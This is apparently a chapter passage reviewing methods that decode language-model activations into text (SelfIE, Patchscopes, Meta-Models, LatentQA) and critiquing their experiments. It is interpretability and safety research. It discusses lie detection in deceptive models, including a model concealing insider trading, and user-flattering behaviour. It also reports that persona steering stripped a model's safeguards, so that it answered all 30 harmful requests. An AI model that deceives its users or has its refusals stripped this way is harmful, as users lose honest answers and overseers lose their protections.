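DeViL and ELM need thousands or millions of labelled examples. SelfIE and Patchscopes avoid this by using what language models can already do. A chat model can summarise a message when asked, so perhaps it can also summarise an activation inserted in place of the message.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, tested this mainly on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, a large chat model from Meta. Suppose the aim is to describe the model's activation at "175" in the sentence about GPT-3. SelfIE works as follows:

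1. Run the model on the sentence and save the activation $h_i^\ell$, where $\ell$ is the layer and $i$ the position of "175".
2. Give a copy of the same model a new prompt. It contains placeholder tokens followed by a request to summarise the message. SelfIE uses five identical placeholders and starts the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".
3. Run this prompt as far as layer $k$, then overwrite the vector at each placeholder position $s$ with the saved activation:

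$$\bar h_s^k \leftarrow h_i^\ell$$

4. Let the remaining layers run. Attention can now carry information from the placeholders to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.
5. Repeat for each new word, inserting the activation every time.

By default, SelfIE inserts the activation at layer 3, whichever layer it came from. The new prompt does not include the original sentence, so any correct details about it in the reply must come from the activation or a lucky guess.

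Lucky guesses are common, because a language model tends to keep writing. If the activation encodes only Mount Everest, the model may still write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", and a reader might think that tourism was part of what the activation represented. Chen and colleagues therefore give each word $t_j$ a relevancy score, the difference that the insertion makes to its probability:

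$$r_j = P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j}, h_i^\ell) - P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j})$$

Here $I$ is the prompt and $t_{<j}$ are the words already written. In an invented example, "Everest" might have a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it, for a score of 0.89. After "Mount Everest is a popular", "tourist" might have a probability of 0.60 either way and score zero. The score can miss information that the activation encodes. If the activation encoded tourism, "tourist" could still score close to zero because the earlier words already make it likely.

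To measure accuracy, Chen and colleagues used short texts from TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games, in which objects change state. They took the activation at the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between two possible states. The model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accuracy was higher at later layers. A linear probe needed about 100 training examples to match this. The method is therefore useful when no labels exist, but 100 examples is a modest number, and Chen and colleagues had 9,500 for their probes.

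The TextWorld test is also much narrower than SelfIE's intended use. A choice between two given answers is easier to check than an open-ended description, and the most striking results in the paper are open-ended. In one, the model answers "Yes" to a moral dilemma, and the descriptions suggest that it was going along with majority opinion. Nobody knows the true reason for the answer, so the descriptions may be correct or merely plausible.

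An editing experiment gives firmer support. Chen and colleagues wrote prompts about conflicts between humans and aliens that told the model to put humans first, and it always did. They then adjusted layer 6 so that, for one example, it produced a vector that SelfIE had described in terms of equality. On 100 new scenarios, the model treated humans and aliens equally in 96% of its answers, compared with 1% when the vectors were chosen at random. The descriptions were therefore a good guide to which vector to use, though a vector from any passage about equality might have worked without a description.

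*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) appeared slightly before SelfIE, and the two groups worked independently. It treats SelfIE's kind of insertion as one case of a general procedure. A researcher chooses the new prompt, the position in it, the model that runs it, the layer at which to insert the activation, and a function that transforms the activation beforehand. The logit lens also fits this scheme, since it inserts the unchanged activation at the last layer. The tuned lens applies a learned correction first.

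Different prompts extract different information from an activation. To recover a model's next-token prediction from a middle layer, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt of tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and put the activation where the next token would be. From layer 10 onward, this matched the model's final prediction more often than either lens did on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. All the methods did badly in the first ten layers.

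Their prompt for identifying people and things consists of a few names with short descriptions, followed by a placeholder. They ran Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and inserted the activation at the last token, "Wales", from successive layers:

| Layer | Start of the generated description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns |
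| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales |

The model appears to build up the meaning of the phrase from right to left as attention brings in earlier words. Neither a probe nor the logit lens could easily have shown this. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found the same trend across 400 names. The generated descriptions grew more similar to the opening of the relevant Wikipedia article over the first five layers, then slowly less similar.

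They also compared the method with probes on 12 tasks about facts and common sense. For example, they took the activation at "States" in a sentence about the United States and inserted it at the "x" in "The largest city in x". The method was significantly more accurate than the probe on six tasks and significantly less accurate on one. On the task about companies' chief executives, the method scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%.

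Several features of this comparison favor Patchscopes. Patchscopes got credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one insertion layer, whereas the probe had to rank the right answer first. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, so the probes had very little training data. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also kept only the facts that the model could already complete correctly.

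If an activation encodes only the identity of a company, the language model's later layers can look up the company's chief executive while answering the question, so a correct answer doesn't show that the name was in the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the information can be decoded from the activation with the help of the layers above it. A linear probe has no such knowledge to draw on, so a high score for the probe is better evidence that the activation encodes the answer in a simple form.

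### Why hidden vectors make poor inputs

Both methods depend on layers that were never trained on this kind of input. Each transformer layer learned its weights from the vectors that the previous layer usually produces. At layer 3, a vector is still fairly close to a token embedding. By layer 40, it also contains what the next 37 layers added to the residual stream. Inserting the layer 40 vector at layer 3 therefore gives layer 4 an input unlike any it normally receives.

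Chen and colleagues gave a reason why a model might still be able to interpret a vector inserted at a different layer from the one it came from. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so vectors from different layers may share a common form. The results suggest this is partly true. A model can extract some information from such a vector, but how much depends on details that should not matter.

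One of those details is the insertion layer. In the TextWorld test, accuracy was generally higher when Chen and colleagues inserted the activation before layer 20 of the 70B model. With later insertion, too few layers may remain to carry the information to the end of the prompt. Inserting a vector at the layer it came from avoids the mismatch, but the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder as an ordinary "x", and later words can still attend to the vectors those layers produced. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think this contamination may explain why their descriptions got worse after the fifth layer.

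The best insertion layer may therefore vary between cases. Ghandeharioun and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could try every layer and count a success if any worked. Someone investigating an unfamiliar activation would see a different description for each layer and have no obvious way to choose between them.

The versions of LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters did worse than the 70B version, mostly because they more often failed to follow the instruction to choose one of the two states. This happened in 27% of the 7B model's answers, 18% of the 13B model's and 4% of the 70B model's. When Chen and colleagues counted only answers that followed the instruction, the three models were about equally accurate. In the smaller models, the activation may have been readable even when the prompt didn't produce a valid answer.

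A stronger model can sometimes help describe a weaker one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted activations from the 7B version of Vicuna into the 13B version and got better descriptions of names. For their experiments on next-token prediction, they first had to learn a linear conversion between the two models' vectors. In the Pythia family, the larger model described even its own activations worse, and using it to describe the smaller model helped less.

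These failures are hard to spot because the model writes fluent text whatever vector it receives. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) say that both methods are often brittle and attribute this to the difference between hidden activations and embeddings. They address it by training the decoder on the activations it will receive.

### Training a second model to answer yes or no

In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) also replaced SelfIE's untrained decoder with a trained one, hoping to detect deception. If a model lies about something people can't check, its output won't reveal the lie, but its activations might. A decoder that could recognise lying without training on lies would be especially useful, since nobody can collect examples of every way a future model might deceive.

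Costarelli and colleagues took the placeholder method from SelfIE and the idea of a "meta-model", one network that interprets another, from Langosco and colleagues (2024). Some earlier meta-models worked on a network's weights. For example, *Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability*, a Cambridge thesis, describes a transformer that predicts facts about a network's training from its weights alone. Costarelli and colleagues instead gave their meta-model activations and a question in English.

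Their subject model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the decoder was Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft. They first prompted Llama to behave in a particular way. To produce negative sentiment, for instance, they wrote a short conversation in which Llama had already given several harsh opinions of a film and had to continue. They saved the activation of one token at every fourth layer. They then gave Phi-2 a yes/no question about Llama's behavior along with a row of placeholders, and replaced the placeholders with the saved activations just after the embedding step.

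Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries and Phi-2's vectors have 2,560, so something must have converted one into the other, but the paper doesn't describe this step. The omission is serious because the mismatch between vectors is the method's main difficulty, and it makes the experiment hard to reproduce.

Phi-2 was trained on combinations of four datasets, which covered the sentiment of film reviews, emotions in Reddit comments, the language of a text (one of six), and sentiment in those six languages. It was then tested on detecting whether Llama was lying, using 380 questions that Llama could not have seen in training, such as ones about invented characters. The prompt supplied the correct answer, so an answer that contradicted it was a lie rather than a mistake. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score 0.5.

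| Training data for Phi-2 | Accuracy on lie detection |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.2 |
| Sentiment | about 0.75 |
| Sentiment, emotion and language | about 0.5 |
| All four datasets | about 0.65 |

Each score is an average over only two runs. A model could score 0.5 without using the activations, by answering "yes" every time. The result of interest is therefore the rise from 0.5 to 0.75, not the whole jump from 0.2, which Costarelli and colleagues describe as a drastic improvement. The untrained model probably scored below 0.5 because it often replied with something other than "yes" or "no", much as the smaller LLaMA models ignored SelfIE's instructions. Training on any of the datasets would teach it the format.

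That rise is large, and it is surprising that training on film reviews helps detect lies at all. But it comes from one of the best of several combinations, and with only two runs each, some will look good by chance. More data did not reliably help. Adding emotion and language data to the sentiment data brought accuracy back to about guessing level, and the model trained on all four datasets did worse than the one trained on sentiment alone. Costarelli and colleagues suggest that the datasets may interfere with one another.

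They repeated the experiment with InternLM2.5, a chat model with seven billion parameters. The paper is unclear about whether InternLM2.5 replaced the decoder or the subject, because a caption presents it as the decoder while the text compares it with Llama, the subject. The multilingual sentiment data helped in both experiments. The language identification data mostly didn't help in the original experiment but helped in some combinations in the repeat. Two pairs of models are too few to tell whether any particular kind of training data improves generalisation.

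Costarelli and colleagues conclude that meta-models generalise better to new tasks than probes do. The revised version of their paper still reports no results for a probe, so the claim has no direct support. A decoder can accept a question about lying and a sentiment probe can't, which is an advantage of the decoder. But researchers could apply the sentiment probe to the lying examples and see whether its score separates lies from honest answers. If it does, the transfer comes from some similarity between negative and dishonest activations in Llama, and Phi-2 adds little.

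The other natural baseline is a probe trained on simple examples of dishonesty. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained such probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on short role-playing scenarios. It then tested them on more realistic cases, including one in which a larger Llama model conceals insider trading. This also tests generalisation, and is harder than the test with the 380 questions, where both the lying and the correct answer come from the prompt.

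Methods that rely on activations may detect prompted lying more easily than other lying, since the activations can encode the prompt's encouragement to lie as well as the lie itself. *Did You Lie*, a later comparison of four lie detectors, including two activation probes, found that all four got better at detecting prompted lying as the subject models became more capable. The detectors that used activations did much worse on models trained to lie.

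## LatentQA: training a decoder on questions and answers

SelfIE and Patchscopes rely on a model that hasn't been trained to interpret activations, and Costarelli and colleagues trained their decoder only to answer yes or no. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues proposed training a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations, with both questions and answers in ordinary language. They called this task LatentQA ("latents" is another word for activations) and their training method Latent Interpretation Tuning. Karvonen and colleagues, who built activation oracles a year later, credit them with introducing both.

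A LatentQA system takes activations and a question, such as "What biases does the LLM have of the user?", and returns a written answer. Pan and colleagues count SelfIE and Patchscopes as earlier LatentQA systems. They contributed a large set of training examples.

Pan and colleagues took the idea for LatentQA from visual instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to answer questions about images. ChatGPT or GPT-4 turns captioned images into questions and answers, and the model being trained learns to give those answers when it receives the image. LatentQA replaces the image with activations, which is harder because activations don't come with captions.

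The paper's stated purpose changed between its first version, in 2024, and the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. According to the 2024 abstract, most interpretability methods produce circuits, vectors or single numbers, which people can't immediately understand. The abstract then lists uses for a decoder that produces text, including controlling the sentiment of a model's writing and drawing out harmful capabilities. The 2026 abstract instead presents the decoder as "a more expressive probe", on the grounds that ordinary probes output a single number or token, which limits the behaviors they can detect. The sentiment experiment is now in an appendix, and the abstract emphasizes checking the decoder against known answers more than the first version did.

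This claim is more demanding because a probe has to be accurate. Even a rough description in English may be useful, since it is easier to read than a vector.

In both versions, Pan and colleagues aim to predict the subject model's behavior from its activations on the prompt, before it writes any of its reply.

### From an instruction to a question and an answer

Most prompts are no use for this kind of training, because the subject model answers a prompt like "What color is the sky?" in its usual style, which leaves little to ask about. Pan and colleagues therefore put an instruction, which they call the control, before the ordinary prompt, which they call the stimulus. With the control "Imagine you are a pirate", the model replies "It be blue, matey".

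Another language model then writes a question and answer, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The researchers run the subject model on the text and save its activations. During training, the decoder receives these activations and the question, and learns to produce the answer.

Pan and colleagues wrote an initial list of controls by hand and extended it with OpenAI's o1-preview. After removing near-duplicates, they had o1-preview expand each control into a short dialogue with an instruction from the user, the assistant's agreement to follow it, a stimulus and a reply. o1-preview then wrote two kinds of question about each dialogue, descriptive and reasoning. For a control about using humor in difficult situations, one descriptive question is about the assistant's strategy, and the answer is that it suggests reflecting on humor. One reasoning question is about how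 the assistant would respond to a stressed user, and the answer is that it would brainstorm humorous activities.

The dataset has 16,732 items of three types:

- 4,670 goals, such as putting alliteration in the next sentence
- 3,359 personas, such as a survivalist or someone dogmatic
- 8,703 extractive items, which put a piece of information in the context, such as a fact about the 1996 Olympics, and ask about it

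Just over half of the data therefore trains the decoder to recover stated information. The rest covers goals and personas, which are closer to the paper's aim.

The stimulus must not reveal the control, or the decoder could guess the answer without any trace of the instruction. The prompt for o1-preview illustrates this with a rejected example in which the goal is to ask a paradoxical question and the user's message mentions a fascination with brain teasers. In the corrected version, the user only asks whether the assistant has any interesting thoughts to share.

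### Hiding the instruction

Giving the decoder the activations of the whole prompt, including the control, would be simplest, but the decoder could then learn to find a word such as "pirate" in the control and repeat it. The residual stream starts from the token's embedding, so the activation at that word may still reveal it halfway through the model. Learning to repeat the word would be useless when no instruction names the behavior.

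Pan and colleagues therefore mask the control in some examples. The subject model still processes "Imagine you are a pirate", but the decoder receives only the activations at "What color is the sky?". These can still carry information about the pirate because the question's tokens attend to the earlier text.

The decoder trains on three kinds of input. One control in the dataset is an instruction for the assistant to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris". The user then says they hesitate to set ambitious goals, and the assistant boasts that it easily surpassed its own last goal.

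| Activations the decoder receives | What the question asks | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How the assistant crafts its responses | With a brief display of self-assured victory |
| Stimulus only | How it will speak about past difficulties | As if overcoming them had been easy |
| Stimulus and reply | What it will say about realistic expectations | That others may need them, but it does not |

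The decoder learns to report properties that the prompt states by training on the control activations, and to find properties that the visible text may only imply by training on the other two kinds. Including the reply also prepares the decoder for activations from text the assistant wrote, since the other inputs come only from prompts.

Pan and colleagues report that decoders trained on simpler data often failed to generalise in early experiments. They give no figures, so it is unclear how much the masking and the variety of inputs each contribute to generalisation.

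Masking blocks the easiest shortcut, but the decoder could still reconstruct the instruction from the activation at "sky", because attention may have copied the word "pirate" itself into it. Answering from reconstructed text is called text inversion, and *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether decoders like this one provide anything more.

### Training the decoder

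The main experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the subject model. The decoder starts as a copy of it, with rank-32 LoRA matrices added for training. Because the copy has the same dimensions, it can take the subject model's activations without an adapter like ELM's.

LatentQA puts placeholder tokens in front of the question and, as in SelfIE, replaces their vectors with the saved activations. Its decoder typically receives about 50 activations, or about 200,000 numbers in total, whereas SelfIE describes one activation at a time.

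Training adjusts the LoRA weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\left(a_t \mid H^{15}, q, a_{<t}\right)$$

where $H^{15}$ is the set of activations from layer 15 of the subject model, $q$ is the question, and $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. This is the usual loss for a language model, applied only to the answer. If the decoder gives "Like" a low probability when the correct answer is "Like a pirate", the loss is high, and training changes the weights to raise that probability.

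Pan and colleagues read activations from layer 15, about halfway through the model, and insert them at layer 0 of the decoder. They chose these layers by training decoders for 25 combinations and comparing their loss on held-out data. With activations from layer 15, the loss was 1.013 for insertion at layer 0, 1.017 at layer 7 and 1.269 at layer 30. The mismatch between layers, a serious problem for SelfIE and Patchscopes, matters less in LatentQA because the decoder learns to handle it during training.

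The choice of reading layer made a surprisingly small difference. With activations from layer 0, which encode little beyond each token's identity, the loss was 1.165. The paper labels its figures for each layer perplexities, but they match the test losses it plots elsewhere. If they are losses, the decoder typically gives the correct token a probability of 36% with layer 15 and 31% with layer 0.

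The average loss is a coarse measure, since many answer tokens are predictable whatever the activation, and some answers can come directly from the instruction's tokens. Still, the small gap suggests that much of the decoder's success on this data comes from knowing the words of the text and the usual form of such answers.

Loss fell with larger models and with more training data. But Pan and colleagues increased the size of the subject model and the decoder together, so the results don't show whether larger models have more readable activations or larger decoders read them better.

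### Identifying a hidden persona

Pan and colleagues tested the decoder on personas that did not appear in its training data. They hid each persona in the system prompt, the instruction that a developer places before a conversation, by writing "Pretend you are X", where X was a famous person or fictional character. The easy set had 25 varied personas, such as Barbie, Gandalf and Cleopatra, and the hard set had 25 scientists.

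The conversations used five instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of requests for chat models, and the same five for every persona. Each method received something different:

- **LatentQA** received only the activations from the user's message. For the easy set, the question was "What is the assistant's persona?" For the hard set, it asked for the assistant's most famous discovery. GPT-4 then used the decoder's answers to choose from the list of 25 names.
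- **SelfIE** produced descriptions of the activations, and GPT-4 again chose a name.
- **GPT-4 alone** received the text of the whole conversation, including the assistant's reply, but no activations.

When a method led to the wrong name, it received another conversation as further evidence, up to five in total. LatentQA scored 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4 on the hard set and 2.7 points higher on the easy set. It scored 77.3 points higher than SelfIE on the hard set and 76 points higher on the easy set.

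One example shows where the advantage over GPT-4 might come from. An assistant told to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, hints in its reply that it is a codebreaker. The hint fits both Shannon and Alan Turing, so the reply alone doesn't reveal which one the assistant is playing. A decoder can identify Shannon from the activations because the subject model has processed the name "Claude Shannon".

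The user's messages are the same for every persona, so a decoder that only reconstructed them would do no better than chance (4%). The test is therefore good evidence that the decoder can recover something missing from the visible text. It is weaker evidence that the decoder can tell how the model interpreted its instructions, because the persona's name is in the system prompt and a decoder that recovered only the name would do very well.

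The comparison with GPT-4 therefore measures the value of access to the activations more than how well the decoder reads them. An auditor with that access would usually have the system prompt too. A persona trained into the model, rather than set by a prompt, would be a more useful target and probably a harder one.

The size of the advantage also varies between models. With Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, LatentQA scored 90% on the easy set and 80% on the hard set, compared with 76% on both for GPT-4. Here the lead is larger on the easy set. On the hard set it amounts to one persona out of 25, which is weak evidence that LatentQA is better than reading the conversation. SelfIE again did much worse, at 24% and 16%.

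Within the Llama family, decoder scores improved most between one and three billion parameters. The decoder for the one-billion-parameter model scored 30% on the easy set and 12% on the hard set, compared with 96% and 88% for the three-billion-parameter model and 100% and 92% for the eight-billion-parameter model.

Pan and colleagues left out linear probes, arguing that a probe requires the personas in advance. LatentQA doesn't, which is an advantage in open-ended use. But this test ends with a choice from a fixed list of 25 names, so they could have trained a probe with 25 outputs on other conversations. Its score would have shown how easily the persona can be read from these activations.

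### Answering questions about facts

The other reading test reuses six of the factual tasks from *Patchscopes*. The decoder receives activations from a phrase that mentions a subject, such as "the World Cup winner Italy", and has to answer a question about that subject, such as what the country's currency is. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over activations from the first 15 layers. The decoder was trained only on activations from layer 15, so the test also requires it to handle layers it wasn't trained on.

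| Fact requested | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

LatentQA beats Patchscopes on all six tasks, by an average of 38.2 points. It beats the probe on five of the tasks, and its average lead across all six is 32.2 points.

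The comparison with Patchscopes is more informative than the one with the probe, because LatentQA and Patchscopes both use a copy of the same language model, but only LatentQA trains it. The comparison with the probe is seriously flawed because the probes used a different model's activations. Pan and colleagues copied the probe's scores from *Patchscopes*, which came out before Llama 3.

As with Patchscopes, a correct answer doesn't show that the activation encoded the fact, because the decoder may extract only "Italy" from the activation and supply the euro from its own prior knowledge. Pan and colleagues credit this knowledge for the decoder's ability to answer questions unlike those in its training data.

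Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, raise this as a general objection to decoders that receive a question along with the activation. Such a decoder extracts information and answers in a single step, so its output mixes what the activation encodes with the decoder's prior knowledge. When the answer is wrong, it is also hard to tell whether the decoder failed to extract the information or failed to use it. They propose first reconstructing the text from the activation, then having a separate model answer from that reconstruction, which a person can inspect.

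Their comparison does support training a decoder. They reran the existing methods on their own data, using one activation from the last token of a short text and asking about the text's gist and a detail. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LatentQA scored 0.475 out of 1, compared with 0.120 for SelfIE and 0.027 for Patchscopes. With a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, the scores were 0.516, 0.044 and 0.017. The advantage of a trained decoder therefore extends beyond the tests that Pan and colleagues chose. But these questions are about the input text, so they don't test whether a decoder can predict how the subject model will behave.

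### Steering the subject model through the decoder

Barez and colleagues point out that a decoder's answer, like a probe's score, doesn't show whether the subject model uses the decoded information. Pan and colleagues partly address this problem, because they can also run the decoder in reverse to change the subject model's behavior.

For example, suppose the subject model is about to answer "How should I spend ten dollars?" in its usual style. The decoder receives its activations $h$ and the question "How will the model speak?" The answer "Like a pirate" will have a low probability. Since the decoder is a neural network, calculus gives the direction in which to change each activation so that this probability rises fastest:

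$$g = \nabla_h \log p_\theta(a \mid h, q)$$

Moving $h$ a small step along $g$ and repeating makes the decoder more likely to describe the activations as those of a model about to speak like a pirate. If the decoder's descriptions are accurate, the subject model should then speak like a pirate.

Changing activations this way for every new prompt would be slow. Pan and colleagues instead use the gradient to update the subject model's weights, training a small set of LoRA matrices on ordinary requests from Dolly, another public dataset. After that, the model shows the new behavior without the decoder.

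The decoder also produces the target answers. The researchers give the subject model an instruction such as "Please speak like a pirate", pass its activations to the decoder, and ask the decoder 15 fixed questions about the assistant's persona. They use the resulting question-and-answer pairs as targets, which keeps the targets close to the kind of text the decoder trained on.

The main quantitative test was reducing stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs, a standard dataset for this, contains pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as a claim that people who live in "trailer parks" or "mansions" are alcoholics. A model without the stereotypes should give the two versions similar probabilities, and should prefer the stereotyped version about half the time. Pan and colleagues compared their method with four others:

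- a prompt telling the model to be unbiased
- representation engineering (RepE), which steers along a direction found by contrasting "biased" and "unbiased" prompts
- supervised fine-tuning on unbiased sentences
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the unbiased sentence to the biased one

| Method | Mean difference in log-likelihood | Stereotyped sentence more likely |
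|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.05 | 64.3% |
| Prompt | 3.95 | 67.9% |
| RepE | 4.38 | 61.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.61 | 64.5% |
| DPO | 3.82 | 61.7% |
| LatentQA | 3.70 | 60.9% |

LatentQA scores best on both measures, and Pan and colleagues report that it is the only method with a statistically significant improvement on both. But the improvement is modest. With a difference of 3.70, one sentence is still typically about 40 times as likely as the other, down from 57 times. Some difference is unavoidable because the words that vary are not equally common.

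The lead over DPO is also within the margins of error (about 0.09 for the first measure and 1.2 points for the second), so it is fairer to say that LatentQA did about as well as DPO. That is still impressive, because LatentQA needed only an instruction, while DPO trained on StereoSet, a dataset of labelled biased and unbiased sentences that closely resembles the test.

On Gemma-3-4b-it, LatentQA reduced the mean difference from 5.59 to 5.07, again the best result. The share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence was more likely fell from 57.3% to 47.6%, slightly below the ideal of 50%. DPO came closer, at 51.2%.

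The results for sentiment were mixed. Pan and colleagues gave the model openings that usually lead to text of one sentiment and tried to produce the opposite. RepE was better at producing positive text, scoring 3.19 to LatentQA's 2.83 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). LatentQA was slightly better at producing negative text, scoring 2.41 to RepE's 2.52.

Other experiments steered Llama toward behaviors absent from the decoder's training data. After steering, Llama mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every reply, even when asked for a recipe. In the samples shown, RepE produced bridge puns that broke down into gibberish, while the text from LatentQA stayed fluent. RepE works by finding a single direction in the activations, and Pan and colleagues suggest that such personas probably don't correspond to one. They did not test this explanation directly.

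They also steered the model toward personas such as a rogue biologist or hacker. By their own manual count, it then gave harmful responses to all 30 harmful requests, up from none, and to 87% of 30 harmless requests. Such steering could help auditors find out what a safety-trained model is capable of, but anyone with access to the weights could use it to remove the model's safeguards. They compared the steered model only with a model whose weights were unchanged, so the results don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have done the same with less effort.

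The steering results are the best evidence that the decoder has learned something about how the subject model works. If it had learned only an arbitrary link between activations and answers, following its gradients would change the decoder's answers without making the subject model talk about bridges. But the results support only the claim that the decoder has learned a general concept, such as a persona, and not that each of its answers is correct. Its gradients may steer the model into pirate speech even if the decoder misdescribes activations that no one has altered.

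### What the training labels describe

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for activations and that the decoder may therefore hallucinate. They reply that a hallucinating decoder could not do so well on the reading tests or steer the model successfully. This argument is reasonable for the decoder's average performance but less reassuring about any single answer, since a decoder that gets 70% of facts right states its wrong answers just as fluently.

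The lack of ground truth also affects training. The label "Like a pirate" comes from the instruction, and the method assumes it is also true of the activation. The main text of the paper says the questions and answers concern the subject model's replies, but the project page says GPT writes them about the controls. The published prompts mostly agree with the project page. The prompt for descriptive questions supplies only the instruction and the assistant's agreement to follow it. The abstract on the conference website calls the dataset "pseudo-labeled", but the abstract in the published paper does not.

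Such a label is correct only if the subject model takes in the instruction, represents the resulting behavior by layer 15, and carries that information to the tokens whose activations the decoder receives. If the subject model ignores the instruction, the label is wrong, and the decoder learns to report a pirate persona that the subject model has not adopted.

Pan and colleagues found that the subject model did not always follow simple instructions. They made some controls more emphatic, telling the model to express the persona as much as possible in all its responses. For other examples, they had o1-preview write the whole dialogue, including the reply, because it followed the controls better. This makes the text consistent with the label, but the subject model only reads the reply in these examples, and the training data doesn't include what it would have said itself.

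The answers to reasoning questions also assume that Llama would follow an instruction the way o1-preview predicts. For example, o1-preview predicted that an assistant with a humorous goal would brainstorm humorous activities for a stressed user. That prediction may be wrong for Llama even if it is a good guess about a cooperative assistant.

Another limitation, according to Pan and colleagues, is that three types of control may cover too few behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues make a related criticism of early LatentQA work as a whole, that it trained decoders for narrow purposes and did not test them on tasks very different from their training.

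For most chat models and most instructions, the labels are probably close to the truth, because these models are trained to follow instructions. The labels are least reliable in the cases that matter most for safety, such as when a model is told to be honest but intends to deceive the user. The label for its activations would still describe the assistant as honest. A decoder trained on many such examples would learn to report what the model was told to do, even when the model's activations encoded something else.

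## Taking training labels from the model's own behaviour and features

An instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" gives a decoder a correct training label only if the subject model follows it. In 2025, three projects instead took their labels from the subject model's replies, measurements inside the model, and changes that researchers had trained into its weights. All three followed Pan and colleagues in fine-tuning a language model to answer questions about a model's internals.

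### What a model assumes about its user

Chat models make assumptions about their users. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, the model may answer in euros. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) extracted a chat model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its internal state. Transluce, which had described Llama's neurons a year earlier, then trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about such assumptions (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*). The group wanted to detect when a model flatters users whose opinions it has inferred, or gives worse answers to people who are unlikely to notice.

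Their training data, SynthSys, starts with 80 user attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For each value, the researchers generated system prompts that reveal it and user questions whose answers should depend on it. In one pair, the system prompt says the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

So far the label still describes the prompt. To check it against the model's behavior, Choi and colleagues sampled two replies from the subject model and asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which value of the attribute each reply assumed, if any. Averaging the answers gives a probability $p(a)$ for each value $a$, which the paper calls the model's revealed belief. They then repeated the process without the system prompt to get a baseline, and kept a pair with the intended value $a^*$ only if

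$$a^* = \arg\max_a p(a) \quad\text{and}\quad p(a^*) > p_{\text{baseline}}(a^*) + 0.01$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that the judge gives "monthly" a probability of 0.6 after reading the calorie advice, compared with 0.2 when the system prompt is missing. The pair then stays in the dataset. If the model recommends 2,000 calories whoever is asking, the judge will mostly choose "none of the above", and the pair is dropped. The second condition filters out replies that may reflect only the model's default assumptions. For example, if a system prompt places the user in the United States, an explanation of how to renew an American driving licence fits the label, but it is no evidence that the model used that information if the model gives the same advice without the system prompt.

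The filter kept 78,964 of 399,232 pairs, or about 20%, for the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and 26% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Many of the rejected replies may have revealed nothing about whether the model followed its system prompt, so the rejection rates don't measure how often the models ignored it. Two stronger models then checked the remaining examples again and turned each into several questions and answers. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, as with LatentQA's masked controls.

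A label that passes the filter has a clear advantage over an instruction because the model has acted on it at least once. But the filter only removes pairs in which the prompt and the behavior disagree, and never replaces the label with what the model assumed instead. A decoder that reconstructed the system prompt from the activations would still get every training answer right. The filter also doesn't show that the assumption is present in the activations at the user's question, because the model may attend to the system prompt only when it starts to write its reply.

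### Does the decoder report the assumption or the facts?

The best test of this difference uses PRISM, a collection of real conversations in which the model's assumption about a user can differ from the demographic details the user reported. To find out which gender Llama 8B assumed, Choi and colleagues asked it to write a Wikipedia-style summary box and an obituary for the user, and kept the conversation if both implied the same gender.

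The decoder agreed with the users' true gender 61% of the time and with Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time. When asked directly, Llama gave the true gender 56% of the time. The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on the true genders, although the probe received activations from only five tokens. This result is a reason for caution, because researchers often train probes on true labels to find out what a model believes.

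It is less clear how the decoder reached its answers. It started as a copy of Llama, so it could have recovered the user's message from the activations and then made the same stereotyped guess as Llama. The test also covers only one attribute in one model, because the researchers found no suitable follow-up requests for the others. For example, when asked to write a story about the user, the Llama models almost always made the main character female.

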